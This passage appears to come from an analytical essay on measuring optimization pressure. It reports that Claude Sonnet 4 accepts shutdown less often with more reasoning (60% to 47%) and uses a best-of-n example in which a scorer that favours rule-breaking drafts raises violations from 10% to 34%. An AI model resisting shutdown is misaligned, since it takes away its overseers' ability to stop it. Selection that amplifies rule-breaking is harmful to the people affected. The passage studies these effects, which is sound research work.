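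One can still calculate the change in behaviour afterward. If the base policy is Claude Sonnet 4 with its shortest reasoning, the fall in its rate of accepting shutdown from 60% to 47% implies a KL divergence of at least 0.034 nats in its answers. A rise from 60% to about 72.5% would give the same figure, so someone who saw only the divergence couldn't tell whether more reasoning had made the model more or less likely to accept shutdown.

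Knowing how hard a system optimizes isn't enough to predict how it will behave, as a simple case of best-of-n shows. Suppose one draft in ten breaks a safety rule, and two systems each choose among four drafts, which is two selection bits. If the first system's scorer always prefers drafts that break the rule, its violation rate rises from 10% to 34%. If the second system's scorer always prefers drafts that comply, its violation rate falls to 0.01%, because a violation gets through only when all four drafts break the rule.

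With n drafts, a bad scorer can make violations at most n times as likely, but a good scorer can make them far rarer than one nth of the original rate, as it does here. Cutting the number of drafts from four to one would therefore make the first system safer but make the second a thousand times more likely to break the rule.
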